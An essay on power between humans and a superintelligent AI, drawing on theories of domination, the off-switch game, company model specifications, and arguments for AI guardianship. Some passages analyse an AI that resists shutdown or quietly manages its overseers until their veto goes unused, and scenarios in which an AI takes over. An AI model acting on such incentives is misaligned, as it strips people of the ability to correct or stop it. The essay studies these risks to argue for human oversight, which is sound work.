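# Power between humans and a superintelligent AI: who would hold it, how it could be checked, and the political models used to describe it

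## What it means for one party to have power over another

Power between people and a superintelligent AI is a subject for political philosophy as much as for computer science. It concerns who would give the orders if an AI came to far exceed human ability, which side would need the other, and whether either could protect itself against the other's decisions. Writers on the subject have taken most of their models from older relations between unequal parties. Some picture the AI as a servant under human command. Others picture it as a guardian who governs because it knows best, a foreign power with whom people make treaties, or one of several powers that hold each other in check. These models lead to very different advice, and part of the disagreement comes from words, especially "control" and "domination", that people use loosely in everyday speech.

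"Superintelligence" has a fairly settled meaning. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as an intellect far better than even the ablest people at almost everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could do only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they don't qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect and do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. Social skills are the most relevant part of the definition for questions of power. An AI that excelled only at physics would need somebody to act on its results, but one that also excelled at strategy and persuasion might not. The *capability gap* is the difference in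 ability between such an AI and the people or institutions that deal with it.

Bostrom also warned against assuming that such a system would have human motives. People are rarely willing slaves, but an AI could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. It could also have an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and resist every attempt to change that goal. This range of possible goals is a reason to start with what each party can do to the other, regardless of what either wants.

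No superintelligence exists yet, but the question of who would hold power has become a practical one. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included in the comparison, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders must also take part of the case on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration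 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast earlier, mainly because of METR's estimate. They now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Because this forecast relies on METR's estimate, the two are not independent evidence. Even if such AI arrived five years later than forecast, that would be very little time by the standards of constitution-writing.

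### Control, dependence, domination and legitimacy

*Control* is the ability to direct, correct or stop another agent, even when that agent would prefer otherwise. *Dependence* is needing another party to get or do something. *Domination* is being subject to another party's power to interfere in one's choices at will, even if that party never uses it. *Legitimacy* is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule or to rule well.

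Control, dependence, legitimacy and domination do not always occur together. Suppose the chair of a tennis club got the post through a miscounted vote. She has some control, because she can cut off a speaker at the annual meeting. But she does not dominate the members, because they need nothing from her, she has no right to the post, and they can overturn her rulings or vote her out if she abuses her position. A patient depends completely on a surgeon, but the surgeon must get the patient's consent beforehand, can be sued for any abuse, and has no right to run the patient's life. A supply teacher whom the class ignores has legitimacy but none of the other three.

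Domination is the hardest kind of power to find on its own, because anyone who can interfere with others at will can usually direct them too. Philosophers' standard example is a kindly slave owner who gives no orders and lets the people he owns live as they please, but could sell any of them tomorrow. Domination can therefore exist without mistreatment. It is also distinct from dependence, since he may need their labour far more than they need anything from him.

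Dependence on an AI can also weaken people's control over it. If hospitals and power grids ran on an AI, its operators might have a working off switch that nobody dared to use.

### Pettit's three conditions

The concern with domination is an old one. Aristotle had already distinguished rule over free people from rule over slaves, and the Romans, as Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recounts, used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that left a slave dependent on a master's will. Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done the most to revive the idea. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes the definition Pettit gave in 1997, on which one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

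1. It has "the capacity to interfere". Interference means removing an option from someone's choice, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Deception and manipulation therefore count along with force.
2. It can do so "on an arbitrary basis", meaning at will or more or less at will.
3. The interference would fall "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make". Domination can thus cover some of a person's choices and leave others alone. It becomes plainly objectionable, for Pettit, when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts or managing one's own affairs.

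Pettit gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out on politics but lets the worker say anything at election time. Because the worker speaks by permission, Pettit calls this latitude rather than liberty. Under his "eyeball test," people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

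To dominate others, an agent must have a capacity to interfere that is ready for use, and must know that it has it. A man who left his gun at home does not dominate the people in the park, and neither does a visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in her bag. Pettit also distinguishes between an existing agent that can interfere with someone and the possibility that such an agent might appear one day. Only the former is domination. By this standard, a superintelligence that nobody has built dominates no one, and worry about it should scale with the probability that it will be built. Once it existed and could interfere at will, people would also have grounds to object to being dominated, however unlikely it was to use that power.

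Jeremy Waldron, one of the critics Gädeke discusses, rejects that further complaint. He thinks the prospect of interference is what matters, and that talking about the capacity to interfere is a roundabout way of estimating how likely interference is. On his view, an AI that was almost certain to stay kind would be almost unobjectionable. On Pettit's view, the main problem would remain even if the AI were kind, and Robert Sparrow builds on this view when he argues that even a kind AI would be a master.

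Philosophers also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. It might be arbitrary when no rule constrains it, when the people subject to it do not control it, or when nothing forces it to track their interests. If an AI's design reliably bound it to human interests but nobody could overrule it, its power would certainly be arbitrary by the control standard, though arguably not by the interests standard. Pettit favoured the interests standard in his earlier work but favours the control standard in his later work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds that only external checks reduce domination, except where an inner obstacle is as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis. It is not obvious whether a value trained into an AI is more like such a neurosis or more like a good intention.

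The most common objection to Pettit's definition is that it counts too many people as dominating others. A gentle giant could overpower most of his neighbours, a gifted talker could cheat gullible people out of their savings, and a devoted carer could push a frail patient down the stairs. If all of them dominate others, the term means little. Pettit accepts part of this objection, granting that even loving parents dominate their children in a state of nature. A better reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only what a person can do without risking a penalty. A surgeon who could be sued for abuse therefore differs from a slave owner, even though the law does not make abuse impossible. This reply works only where somebody can detect the abuse and impose the penalty. Other surgeons can testify about a surgeon's conduct, but it is unclear who could testify about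 a superintelligence's.

Gädeke goes further and argues that individual ability is never enough for domination, which requires a social structure of laws or norms that systematically empower some people and disempower others. An enslaved man may be stronger and cleverer than his owner, but the owner is backed by property law and the people who enforce it. A mugger has no such backing, so in her view he does not dominate his victim. This is a useful corrective to the assumption that the more intelligent party must end up dominant, but it may not apply to an AI that is vastly more capable than people. The owner's legal power depends on other people's ability to enforce the law, and a wide enough capability gap could remove that ability or let the AI rewrite the norms in its own favour.

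### Domination and subordination

Pettit's 2026 draft paper answers a rival account by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that the deeper complaint is *subordination*, or ranking as another person's inferior. Subordination has more sources than domination does. People can be subordinated because someone has power over them, because they have less influence than others over third parties, or because they are given less regard for no good reason.

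Subordination also depends on what the parties think and feel. People can be dominated for years and learn of it only afterwards, but subordination requires that someone register the inequality, for instance when the stronger party exercises or endorses its power or the weaker party submits to it. The accounts also differ on when the inequality becomes objectionable. Pettit looks to the basic liberties, while Kolodny asks whether anything tempers the inequality, as when it is brief, narrow in scope or easy to escape.

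Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can subordinate anyone, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. The same reasoning would seem to exclude an AI, leaving only its owners or operators as possible superiors. Domination is not limited to human beings in this way. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably brings about its goals across varying circumstances, guided by its representation of its surroundings, and a capable AI could qualify under that standard definition. The question already arises with much simpler software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes algorithms that set workloads and penalties for warehouse and delivery workers, who typically have no way to contest the decisions.

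Pettit distinguishes the "horizontal" relations among citizens, which the state should protect from domination, from the "vertical" relation between the state and its citizens. Legitimacy concerns the vertical relation. A ruler could protect every citizen from every other and still have no right to rule. This could also be true of a wiser AI that governed.

### Delegation, and how many powers stand at the top

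Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows more about the work and has different interests, so the homeowner pays in stages, brings in a surveyor and can go to court. People who delegate to an AI are also principals, but a superintelligence might outclass the inspectors and judges they rely on as well.

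The number of such AIs matters as much as their ability. A *singleton* is a world with one decision-making agency at the top, such as an AI or a world government, that no rival can challenge. In a *multipolar* world, several AIs, or the organisations that own them, hold comparable power. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) links the outcome to how quickly AI goes from below human level to far above it. If this took days, whoever got there first could take over before anyone copied the technology. If it took decades, competitors would catch up and drive the leader's profits down towards zero. Tegmark considered it an open question which would happen.

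He also saw that a singleton would have its own problems. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, and to a small AI performing a billion operations a second, that delay would feel as long as four months feels to a person. A planet-wide AI would therefore have to leave most decisions to its local parts and find some way to keep them loyal, which would make it a principal with agents of its own.

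### Twelve futures, sorted by who has the last word

*Life 3.0* also describes twelve possible futures. Conn (2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In some of them, people live alongside cyborgs, who are part machine, and uploads, which are human minds running as software. Conn makes it mostly clear who rules but does not address whether people could take power back, so the last column is an inference.

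| Scenario | Who has the last word | Could people take power back? |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | They keep it while the confinement holds |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | In principle, from other people |
| Reversion | People, without advanced technology | They never lose it |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads, without property | They still share it |
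| Libertarian utopia | Nobody; property rights bind all sides | Unclear; it depends on who can enforce the rights |
| Gatekeeper | An AI on whether anyone builds another superintelligence; otherwise mostly people | Not on that one matter |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI | Only if the AI allows it |
| Protector god | An AI, in secret | Only if the AI allows it |
| Zookeeper | An AI | No |
| Conquerors | An AI | No; it has got rid of them |
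| Descendants | AIs | No; people have made way for them |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No; people have died out |

In these scenarios, whether people like the AI's rule is separate from how much power it has over them. Most subjects of the benevolent dictator approve of its rule, and the people in the zoo lament the rule they live under, but neither group could dismiss the AI. The protector god is the hardest case to judge. It intervenes so discreetly that people feel in charge of their own destiny, and many doubt that it exists. Pettit would call that domination, since people can be dominated without knowing it. On Kolodny's account, it could not be subordination, because the AI is not a human being.

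The enslaved god is the only scenario in which people command a superintelligence, and the command belongs to whoever runs its confinement. Conn notes that these controllers could use the technology and wealth the AI produces for good or bad ends. Everyone else would have to hope that the controllers were kind, or find some way to check them.

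## The case for keeping people in command

Most companies that hope to build superintelligence say that people should stay in charge of it. They say AI should serve people, and people should always be able to stop it, even when the AI is more capable and disagrees. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, stated this position plainly when he announced a team to work on superintelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, he promised systems that would be subordinate and controllable, and his division described the work as keeping people at the top of the food chain.

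The usual argument for keeping people in command is that no one can yet reliably check what a trained AI values, so people need to be able to stop it in case they trained it badly. Obeying a mistaken stop order will usually mean losing some time or some benefit if the AI's values are good, but the same order may prevent an irreversible disaster if they are bad. The argument does not depend on people being wiser than a superintelligence.

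OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that in ethics, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." A better mathematician is more likely to be right about a proof, but two people can disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety without either being mistaken. It isn't obvious that a more intelligent third party should decide for them.

These arguments make *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, a political demand as well as an engineering problem. The engineering problem is how to build an AI that accepts a stop order, and the political claim is that the AI ought to accept one even when it correctly believes the order is a mistake. Democracies ask the same of generals. A general who thinks the president's war plan is foolish may object or resign but may not send tanks into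 the capital, even if the general is a much better strategist.

### What three companies ask of their models

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. All three forbid their models from resisting shutdown. They differ more on when a model may refuse an order.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models now take more consequential actions, often in situations their instructions don't address, and so need good judgment "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Under a new section on oversight, a model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown (summarised in Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It should also voice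 any disagreement with its overseers' decisions and report signs that its oversight is failing (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It may not get round a prohibition by handing the forbidden task to another system.

The Spec also limits what a model may do with its own judgment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If someone is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can point this out and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI applies similar restraint to much larger questions. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which orders to obey by their own view of what is good for society,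 OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. Under this restraint, a model might see a real benefit and not act on it, but it also loses the most respectable reason an AI could have for overruling people, which is that doing so would benefit humanity.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the models it builds in-house, is more openly hierarchical. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, its central principle is that people matter more than AI, which must always be subordinate to them. Models may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, or expand the goals that operators set them. If a model hands work to other AI systems, those systems must keep to limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown orders. Without that rule, those systems could carry on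 after the model was stopped, in which case stopping it would achieve little.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, its AI models must also count any breach of the code as a failure, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. So a model that breaks a rule to complete a job has failed at the job. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

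Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character and explaining its reasons. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, even when the request comes from Anthropic. But it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their reach or resist shutdown. When this kind of safety conflicts with Claude's other ethical commitments, Anthropic wants safety to come first during the current period of AI development. The company admits that this rules out resistance even when resistance would be ethical, and it accepts that drawback.

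| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The model supports it and does not get round it | The model never resists authorised people, and its helpers must obey too | The model may object but not resist |
| Disobedience | It refuses what breaks a hard rule; otherwise it can warn, but the person decides | It refuses what crosses a red line, and fails a task sooner than break the code | It may refuse on grounds of conscience, without deceit or sabotage |
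| Whose orders count | The Spec, then developers, then users | The code outranks operators and users | Broadly Anthropic, then businesses using Claude, then users |

A worker who refuses an order leaves the employer free to find somebody else, which is very different from resisting the order by changing the locks. Anthropic's wider allowance for refusal gives some protection against bad orders from the people in charge. Microsoft's stricter rule makes a model's conduct easier to predict, but more then depends on who counts as authorised. The difference between refusal and resistance would also become less clear if people came to depend on one AI for most of their work. If every copy refused the same order at once, the effect would be close to a general strike by a workforce that nobody could replace.

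In all three documents, the company has the most authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Anthropic goes furthest in limiting its own authority. If thieves stole the model, or if staff tried to train it without authorisation, Claude should stop helping and become passive, and it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say in disputes about safety. In an earlier policy statement, Microsoft said accountability requires both that people oversee the machines and that those who design and run the machines "remain accountable to everyone else". The three documents deal almost entirely with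 the first requirement.

They are also statements of intent. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because a model can behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in new situations.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested an approach that relies less on a model's good character. In October 2026, The Next Web reported his argument that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under somebody else's influence, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. A company can restrict what a model may touch without deciding whether it has motives, just as a bank can require two signatures on large transfers without suspecting its treasurer of theft. But the second signature protects the bank only if the person signing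 understands the transfer. If the treasurer knew far more about finance than every auditor in the country, the bank would be relying mostly on the treasurer's goodwill.

### The off-switch game

It would help if a very capable AI had its own reason to leave the off switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for one in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Their answer was to give the robot a different goal, namely whatever the human wants, and to leave it unsure what that is. The game then runs as follows:

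1. The robot has a plan. It doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the human, but it can assign probabilities.
2. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait.
3. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
4. A human who judges perfectly approves good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting therefore gets the robot the full value of a good plan and nothing worse than zero from a bad one.

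If the human judges perfectly, a robot that waits for the human's decision does at least as well on average as one that acts or switches itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. A stop order gives such a robot useful information about what the human wants.

Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because only good plans go ahead. If the human instead makes the wrong call with probability *e* on either kind of plan, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Deferring is therefore better than switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or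 about 43%, which means the human need only be a little more accurate than a coin toss.

If the robot is surer of its plan, it will defer only to a human who makes far fewer mistakes. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so deferring is now better only if *e* is below 2/11, about 18%. The last row of the table extends the same calculation one step further.

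| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs with probability *e* | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 − 14*e* | 3/7 (about 43%) |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 9 − 11*e* | 2/11 (about 18%) |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2/101 (about 2%) |

An AI therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident and its overseers become less reliable. A wide capability gap would probably cause both, because a superintelligence would often have good grounds for confidence and people would find its plans harder to assess. At 99% confidence, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.2, so a modest loss from waiting would be enough to outweigh that gain.

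In the game, people do better on average when the AI goes ahead, provided its 99% confidence is accurate and its overseers are poor judges. But that confidence can be misplaced. Ryan Carey showed in a 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that programming errors in what such a system believes about human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The incentive can therefore disappear when people most need it. The AI also estimates *e* itself, so if it underrated its overseers, it would stop listening to them too soon.

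The game also gives the robot no way to influence the human's verdict. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an AI that could. He starts with an AI that regards its goal as settled, meaning that it doesn't expect people to teach it anything about the goal or catch its mistakes in pursuing it. For almost any goal, such an AI would see a human veto only as a risk. If there is a 5% chance of an override that would make it lose 10 units of whatever it is after, it loses half a unit on average, and it can gain up to that much by making the override less likely.

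Giving an AI the goal of promoting human welfare offers only limited protection for human command. The goal rules out killing people, since that would destroy the welfare the AI is meant to promote. It does not rule out managing the few people who hold a veto over the AI, by persuading them or by making itself indispensable, until the veto still formally exists but nobody ever uses it. Clark points out that an AI that adds up welfare across a whole population would give almost no weight to the harm to its overseers. If 80 people out of eight billion held the veto, their welfare would make up one part in a hundred million of the total.

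Clark shows that an incentive exists, but he does not predict that an AI will act on it, and whether real systems hold their goals in this settled way is an open question. He discusses criticism from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who thinks the general case that AIs will seek power is weaker than its supporters claim, and finds no reason to expect an AI with randomly chosen desires to favour its own survival. Clark thinks the clearest way out of the problem is for the AI to expect oversight to be useful to it. This agrees with the off-switch game, where deference also depends on the AI thinking it has something to learn.

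Some designers would prefer deference that doesn't depend on doubt. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AIs to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they have no reason to use resources to change when it happens. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach, saying that Claude's commitment to safety should hold regardless of how uncertain Claude is about its own judgment. This is the better approach for a superintelligence, because a reason to defer that is based on doubt would weaken as the AI improved. But it depends entirely on training, and the game gives no reason to expect deference if the training fails.

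### AI as a servant

The oldest picture of an AI under command is the servant. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defended it in a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves". She used "slave" to mean a servant that somebody owns and that is not a person. She thought servants were useful as long as nobody was dehumanised, and that a robot could do the work without being a person. She argued that people should be responsible for what robots do, because people design them, own them and choose their goals. She also thought that calling a robot a person encourages its owners to shift the blame onto it and to spend on it the care and money they owe to other people.

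Bryson also argues that manufacturers have a duty to build robots to which their owners owe nothing. The essay's title makes this duty easy to miss, but it is the part of her argument that matters most for a superintelligence. She says people should avoid making a being that it would be wrong to command, not that they may command any being they can make.

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, objects to the servant model because of what it does to the masters. In *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, on his blog The Technium, he describes five ways of relating to AIs, as pets, aliens, spirits, slaves or overlords. He expects the slave model to be common, because people will see machines as disposable and excuse any harshness towards them. The machines might not mind, he writes, but people who mistreat AIs will go on to mistreat people. His only evidence for this is a comparison with cruelty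 to animals. Bryson worries about the opposite mistake, that treating machines as people will lead us to treat people worse. The two concerns are compatible, because a family can teach a child that the household robot isn't a relative and that it's still wrong to scream abuse at it.

The model has a more serious weakness when applied to superintelligence, because ownership gives people the right to give orders but doesn't ensure that those orders are well informed. The owner of a household robot can tell whether the floor is clean. But if a servant ran the household's finances, wrote its letters and advised on every decision, the family might find that they no longer made any decisions of their own, even though the servant's legal status would not have changed.

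### Whether human command would itself be domination

If an AI had interests that count morally, its overseers' power to stop, retrain or delete it whenever they liked would be domination on Pettit's definition, however kindly they used it. By retraining it, they could change what it wanted, a power that Roman slave owners never had. The AI's contentment would not settle whether the arrangement was acceptable, because its overseers would have trained it to be content.

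Supporters of human command reply that nothing yet shows that any AI has such interests. A chess program pursues a goal effectively, but few people think losing harms it. A capable AI may well count as an agent that can dominate others, but that is not enough to make it a possible victim of domination. A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned language from human writing and its makers then trained it in how to describe itself. People plainly do have interests, and they could lose everything if they lost control of a superintelligence.

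This is a good reason to keep the veto today, but not to keep it regardless of what people learn later. Kelly expects people to go on calling AIs machines "no matter how much they grow or learn", and that attitude would permanently settle a question that is still open for lack of evidence. Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and says it hopes to extend the model's autonomy as trust grows. It has also promised to keep the files of the models it has released for as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases. That is a sensible precaution, because pausing an AI protects people almost as well as deleting it, and people can reverse a pause if it proves to be a mistake.

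How far people can avoid dominating an AI while keeping a veto over it depends on which standard of arbitrary power applies. On the interests standard, rules could make the veto less arbitrary, for example by letting only named officials use it, making them record their reasons, and requiring an independent review before any deletion. On the control standard, which Pettit now favours, the AI would need a real check on its overseers, perhaps through private-law rights it could enforce in court. But a check strong enough to block a shutdown would remove the protection the veto is meant to provide. If the AI's interests count, then on this standard people cannot keep the power to stop it at any time without dominating it. Bryson's advice not to build such an AI would avoid this conflict, but to follow it, manufacturers would have to know before they built a system whether it would have interests,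 and nobody has a reliable test for that.

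## The case for letting a wiser AI govern

People who keep a veto over a superintelligence can overrule it even when it is right. If it warned ministers that a farming policy was about to cause a famine and they ignored it, other people would die because humans had kept the final decision. *Guardianship*, or rule by those who know best without control by the governed, might have saved them. Defenders of guardianship can value freedom and think well of ordinary people. They need only believe that some ways of governing are better than others, and that an AI might come to govern far better than any person.

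Plato made the classic argument in the *Republic*, about a century after Confucius had argued for rule by the worthy. Plato thought ruling was a skill, like navigation. He imagines a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none has learned to steer, and who dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. He wanted philosophers to rule, after decades of training. He also thought that most people cannot tell who has the skill. This strengthens his case against democracy, but it is also a problem for rule by philosophers, because people who can't recognise a good ruler have little reason to trust anyone who claims to be one.

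### What is left of Dahl's objection

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that no human elite could govern as guardians, who would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the virtue to use both for the public good. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) looked at the experts who managed America's nuclear weapons, since few subjects seem to need guardians more. They had the technical knowledge, but nothing in their training qualified them to say whether a country should answer a nuclear attack by killing millions of civilians. Even their technical judgment was narrow. When the United States put several warheads on each missile, critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder.

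Shaveko objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and abilities that governing requires. That may well be true, but it helps only if somebody can identify them, and Dahl observed that no regime had found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them or remove the bad ones.

A superintelligence would answer much of the complaint about knowledge. Dahl proposed that anyone who claimed to have mastered the whole science of government should explain their policies in a dozen fields and let experts in each examine the answers. He was sure that any human would fail this test, but a superintelligence should pass it almost by definition.

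It would do less well on another of his examples, which he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. Most people choose the certain option, then switch to the gamble when the same options are worded differently, and experts are no more consistent than anyone else. An AI could be perfectly consistent, but that would not show that it had chosen rightly unless there is a correct attitude to risk for it to discover.

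Virtue is harder to test than knowledge. An AI has no relatives to enrich, and power might not corrupt it as it corrupts people, but it could have had the wrong goals from the start. Excellent policy papers would not rule this out, because an AI that wanted power for bad ends would write them too. Dahl also pointed out that voters can take back authority they delegate, whereas people who accept guardians give up their authority permanently. Their only remedy is revolution, which would probably fail against a superintelligence.

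Dahl's last argument is that even perfect guardians would deny everyone else the freedom to take part in making the laws, which all citizens have in an ideal democracy. A defender of AI rule could fairly reply that one vote among a hundred million is a small freedom compared with preventing a famine. That reply is weaker for the electorate as a whole, which can change its laws and rulers and would lose that power entirely.

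### Raz's test, applied to a pandemic

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority could be legitimate if it served the people who obeyed it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer is the *service conception* of authority. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

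1. People act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by following their own judgment.
2. The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to those people.

A directive that meets these conditions replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. Someone with good grounds to trust a flood warning leaves instead of averaging the warning with her own hunch about the river. The second condition leaves some choices to the person, however good the adviser. An AI might predict better than you can whom you would be happy to marry and still have no authority to pick your spouse.

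On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. An expert pharmacologist may have no duty to defer to the government on drug safety, because she knows at least as much as it does. If a superintelligence knew more than every expert in every field, such exceptions would disappear, and the first condition would favour obeying it on almost everything.

Suppose a new virus reaches a city and an AI tells residents who have a fever to stay at home for ten days. The AI's authority looks legitimate, because residents already have reason not to infect their neighbours and the AI can predict the spread far better than they can. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts a similar case, in which citizens have voted to take on a duty to limit infection and the government's chief scientist tells them how to do it. But he does not count it as a core case of political authority,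 because the voters have already settled the moral question. A government has to decide moral questions for its citizens, such as how much schooling children should lose to protect the old, or how many small businesses may fail.

People can check a forecaster's record without being able to forecast themselves. Viehoff argues that they can't check moral judgment independently in this way, because their only standard is their own considered view. Citizens who disagree about lockdowns will therefore trust different moral experts, and no single expert will have authority over most of them. A superintelligence might attract wider agreement than any human expert because it did so well at everything else. But its admirers would then be treating skill at forecasting as evidence of good values, an inference Dahl refused to make about weapons scientists.

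Viehoff adds that an expert's reliability benefits people only if they can tell who the expert is. Suppose a mayor gets six in ten pandemic decisions right on her own. A trustworthy AI would get nine in ten right, and an AI that merely seemed trustworthy would get three in ten right. If *q* is the probability that her AI is trustworthy, obeying it leads to the right decision with probability 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). This exceeds her own 0.6 only if *q* is above 50%. If the trustworthy AI never made a mistake, the threshold would fall only to about 43%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a hostile AI's could be far worse than a mayor's.

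*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that under Raz's theory, people need not understand an authority's reasoning but must be able to judge its performance, and that a radical gap in ability threatens their capacity to do so. Performance is easier to judge in some fields than in others. People can count deaths during an epidemic, though not the deaths that another policy would have caused. They would learn much less from the early results of a fifty-year plan. Raz wrote in 2006 that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work do not require this. Without this condition, an AI could have a right to people's obedience that they had no way of discovering.

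### Knowing best and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he debated the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted to give experts more power over economic policy. Estlund accused supporters of such schemes of the *expert/boss fallacy* and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he argued, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. A superintelligence that ruled because it knew best could likewise be the only judge of its own claim.

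Estlund allows that there can be legitimate bosses, but he thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are wrong, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any ranking of citizens into knowers and non-knowers would pass this test, partly because educated people may share a bias that nobody has yet noticed. An AI would avoid part of this problem, because its rule need not rank one group of citizens above another. But it could have absorbed biases from its training data or its makers, and reasonable people could worry about those too.

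Caplan answers that results matter and that majorities also boss people around. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he imagines economists who stop voters from imposing a tariff, and argues that the economists are protecting consumers from the voters. If it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, he asks, isn't it more arrogant to rule them without knowing better? He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would defeat every plausible system, including democracy, since reasonable people can object to all of them.

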